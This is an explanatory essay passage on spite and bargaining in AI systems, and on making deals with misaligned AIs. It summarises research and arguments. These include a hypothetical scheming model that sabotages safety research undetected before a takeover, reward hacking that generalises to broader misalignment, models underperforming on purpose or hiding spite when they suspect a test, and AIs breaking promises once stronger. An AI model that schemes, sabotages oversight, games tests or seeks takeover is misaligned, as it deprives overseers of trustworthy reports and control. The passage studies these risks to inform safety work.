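Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because competitors who can't tell what an AI wants, or who have already made commitments, would react little to the change. They also think that reducing spite matters most if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended. In that case, people may not want the AI that gets worse deals to succeed. On balance, they judge that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to hurt.

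The first part of this reply is strong for today's systems. If competitors can't see an agent's spite, the agent gains no bargaining power from it and still gets into more fights. But the reply weakens if AIs learn to inspect each other's code or training. Competitors could then respond to exactly how spiteful an agent is, and a developer who reduced spite might give up an advantage.

### Making deals with an AI that has the wrong goals

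Developers might be able to bargain even with a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those they intended, if it keeps its promises. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical AI company whose model, in March 2028, secretly seeks power but has little chance of getting it. The model sabotages safety research without being detected. In December, the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

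Redwood Research proposes offering the earlier model a deal. A foundation would hold money for the model's own purposes, and in return the model would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research and report security flaws. The model might accept because it has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control itself, and its successors may have different goals. It might keep to the deal even without any sense of honour, because if most of the payment comes later, from a future in which people are still in control, the model has a stake in that future.

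Distrust can still prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose the model would do some safety work for a guaranteed payment of 40, and the company values the work at 100. If the model thinks there is only a 50% chance that the company will pay, it needs a promise of 80. If the company can't check the work and thinks there is a 70% chance that the model will do it properly, the company values it at only 70. They can't agree, although if they trusted each other they would agree at a price of 60. If both probabilities were 90%, the model would accept a promise of about 44 for work worth 90 to the company.

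*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon. A company can quickly check evidence that a model was underperforming on purpose, but not a promise never to attempt a takeover. The model may doubt the deal too, because developers can feed it false information, it may suspect that an offer is a test, and it can't enforce a contract in court. The taxonomy also points out that people may not want to trade with an AI whose values they find abhorrent, such as one that wants to dominate others sadistically. Spite can thus rule out a deal even if the AI always keeps its word.

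Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer a small, likely payment to a large, unlikely one. In its main example, an AI values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI values x dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01x), which rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1. It thinks a rebellion has a 0.50 probability of succeeding, and that people have a 0.51 probability of keeping a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers the payment if 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.50, which requires about 394 dollars, or about 10 cents a day if paid as a wage. An AI that valued every additional dollar equally would want more than half of the universe's resources.

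This kind of deal can work without the AI having a sense of honour, but vengefulness could lead the AI to reject it. Suppose the AI also got satisfaction worth 0.1 from hurting its developers by rebelling, whether or not the rebellion succeeded. Rebellion would then be worth about 0.6, more than a 0.51 chance of even an unlimited payment, which is worth at most 0.51.

Forethought acknowledges that the plan fails if the AI is nearly certain that a rebellion would succeed. The plan also requires the AI's caution to carry over from small gambles in training to a real chance of taking power. In early experiments on language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high ones.

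### Would an AI keep its word?

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, opposes making deals with an AI that may become superintelligent. It accepts that honour is useful to people because they deal with each other repeatedly. But it argues that natural selection had difficulty producing people who keep promises only when their reputation is at stake, so it produced a general dislike of cheating. On this view, an AI could gain the same benefits by keeping promises strategically, and its training is unlikely to produce the same general dislike.

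According to If Anyone Builds It, human honour is also unreliable when one side becomes much stronger. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. A superintelligent AI would have no punishment to fear either, so it would have no practical reason to give up resources to keep an old promise.

People also can't tell which AIs would keep their promises. The website compares this to buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At $8,000, the buyer should take it only if the chance that it works is better than four in five. Needing a car doesn't make this one more likely to work, and a dishonest seller can give the same assurances as an honest one.

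Two AIs that can read each other's code might be able to make binding deals. The website describes FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code differs. People can't examine an AI in this way, so they might not be able to make such deals with one.

The argument about training shortcuts is weaker for language models because they learn from human writing, in which people often keep promises even when it hurts them. Affonso found that some models usually cooperate in the last round of a game, when cooperating no longer benefits them, even though they made no promises. Imitation might give a model something like honour even if selection alone would not. *If Anyone Builds It* allows for this in weaker AIs but expects the habit to fail as they become much more intelligent. A smarter successor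 may also feel no more bound by an earlier model's promise than an adult does by a promise made at age four.

So Redwood Research and *If Anyone Builds It* disagree less than the titles suggest. Redwood Research wants to make deals with AIs too weak to take over, mostly for things people can check. *If Anyone Builds It* mainly argues against letting an AI become superintelligent in exchange for a promise. If a weak AI reveals its misalignment today, that evidence is useful whatever its successors do.

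### Can an AI keep promises without taking revenge?

The same selection argument supports promises and threats, but ordinary training doesn't treat them equally.

An AI that reliably keeps its promises takes a loss every time somebody trusts it, whereas one whose threats work rarely has to carry them out. Training that ignores reputation pushes against a fully reliable trustee at a rate of 7.5 in the earlier trust game, but at only 0.02 against the agent that retaliates 99 per cent of the time in the deterrence example. If an agent starts out both keeping promises and retaliating, such training may therefore remove the promise-keeping long before the retaliation.

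Developers who want promise-keeping would probably have to reward it directly. They could score an agent on whether it delivers after receiving payment, including in final encounters where it could get away with cheating. This training needn't include any chances for revenge. Letting agents choose their partners would also help, because it favours agents that keep their word over those known for revenge.

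A rule of always doing what one has said would be riskier, because it also covers threats. Macé and colleagues list excessive concern for honour among the other preferences that could make conflict worse. An agent following Gauthier's narrower test would return a favour it had already received but would not carry out a threat that had failed.

Promises to defend others are harder to classify, because a promise to help an ally if someone attacks it is also a threat to the attacker. If the agent never carries out threats that fail to deter, the ally can't rely on it. A developer could limit the agent's help to protecting the ally and stopping the attack, with no punishment afterwards.

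The two dispositions may also be linked in the human writing that models learn from. In the experiment by Buskens and colleagues, people who cared more about others' earnings were also more likely to reject unfair offers. A model trained to act like a fair-minded person might therefore also become more willing to punish. Developers would need to test for this when they train a model to be honest.

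### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite. One is that spite works as a commitment device, which is most likely in games like chicken, where an agent's best response to a more aggressive opponent is to back down. They suggest removing such games from training, but the agent would then get less practice at a common kind of dispute and might handle real ones worse.

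Spite can also directly improve an agent's score when training ranks agents against each other or uses zero-sum games. As discussed earlier, developers could score agents on their own results and replace zero-sum games with other tasks. They could also reward agents partly for helping others, but too much of this reward can make agents do badly against greedy agents, as Piche and colleagues found when agents were trained on both players' points.

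Competition can be useful in training, so replacing it may reduce a model's abilities. *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (2025) describes a method in which two models answer the same prompt and other models judge the answers. The method beat the best alternative by an average of 7 per cent over ten tasks, and by as much as 28.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues also found that self-play on zero-sum games improved a model's reasoning. A good substitute for competition might achieve as much. Developers can also keep comparisons in which no model can lower another's results, because spite gives no advantage in them.

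A third route to such dispositions is imitation of people who retaliate at a loss to themselves. Negotiators also often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, even when both could gain, and an AI could copy this mistake. Developers could give clear instructions about conflict to the people who demonstrate tasks, and filter out spiteful examples. This takes time and judgement, because deterrence and revenge can look identical in a transcript. A crude filter would also remove examples of reasonable punishment, from which a model could learn moderation.

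Finally, training could produce spite by generalizing in an unexpected way, and filtering offers little protection against this. Taylor, Chua and colleagues found in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* that models trained on harmless examples of cheating sometimes became misaligned more broadly. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports a case study in which models became misaligned even though their training data showed no misbehaviour.

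Macé and colleagues suggest addressing this route by searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses. This could expose harsh threats that ordinary training never tests. However, the search requires extra computing power, and the penalties may teach a model to hide its spite in situations that look like tests.

All these remedies assume that developers can influence the motives of an AI that they have otherwise failed to align. If an AI's final goals depend on the order of its training, developers need to know which early motives will last. If those goals depend only on the final training objective, a less competitive objective might help, unless the AI merely pretends to share it. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers can reduce spite in misaligned AIs, but consider it worth some effort because a few of the measures may require few resources.

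### Testing for hidden revenge

In the test suggested earlier, an agent can give up some of its reward after a game to reduce another player's. The test could also hide this punishment from the other player, as Crockett and colleagues did. An agent that only wants to deter would then keep its reward, because the other player would never learn of the loss.

*neuralFOMO* (2025) comes close to such a test. After its opponent made an aggressive move, the model Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. This could have been revenge, envy or an attempt to influence the opponent's next move. Two other models chose the option that increased their lead, but justified it by appealing to ethics and mutual benefit. A tester therefore can't rely on a model's stated reasons, and needs versions of the game that distinguish between possible motives.

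Tests for hidden revenge take many trials. If a model takes revenge in one of every hundred suitable situations, testers need about 300 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The model must also believe that its choice is secret. A model that suspects a test may hold back, so the absence of revenge is weaker evidence about its motives than a single clear case.

### Making conflict less destructive

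Safe Pareto improvements would reduce the damage from conflict without requiring agents to become less demanding. DiGiovanni defines them as changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. These changes could help even if the agents disagree about what is fair, for example if one insists on the Nash bargaining solution and the other on a different standard.

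In one version, agents that fail to settle accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the computing power example, each agent would still have an even chance of winning 100, but neither would lose 20. Each agent's average result after a failed negotiation would rise from 30 to 50.

Another version gives an AI a surrogate goal, which makes it care about something harmless so that others will threaten that instead of something valuable. Suppose an AI that runs a factory also hates the sight of a certain symbol. A blackmailer could threaten to print the symbol instead of burning down the factory, and the AI would be just as likely to give in. If the AI refused, the blackmailer would print the symbol, which is easier than burning down the factory, and the factory would survive.

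Agents could also agree in advance on a less destructive outcome in case their demands clash. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50 per cent of the influence. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under a renegotiation agreement, they make the same demands, but if these clash, both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, which is still a bad outcome but better for both.

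The main difficulty is that agents may demand more once fighting does less damage. In the earlier example, the selfish agent demanded 50 because a real fight was worth only 30. If a simulated war is worth 50, the agent loses nothing by demanding 70. A second agent that still accepts 30 would then be worse off than without the arrangement. DiGiovanni therefore considers requiring each agent to make the same demands as it would if the other had not joined. Other agents have to be able to verify this, which may be difficult.

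Agents might also insist on different improvements and fight over which to use. Developers could rule out some improvements by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for such cases, but each exception could also give a misaligned AI an excuse to change its values.

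The research is at an early stage. DiGiovanni finds that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, and the Center on Long-Term Risk is still working out what to ask of AI companies. At a 2026 summer school, Nathaniel Sauerberg presented a poster on safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify afterwards (Cooperative AI Foundation, *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, 2026).

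A sufficiently spiteful agent would reject even a perfectly enforced arrangement to replace a real war with a simulated one. The replacement saves each agent 20, but a spiteful agent subtracts s times the other's saving from its own, so it values the change at 20(1 − s). An agent with s = 0.5 still gains 10, but one with s = 1.5 loses 10 and would rather fight the real war.
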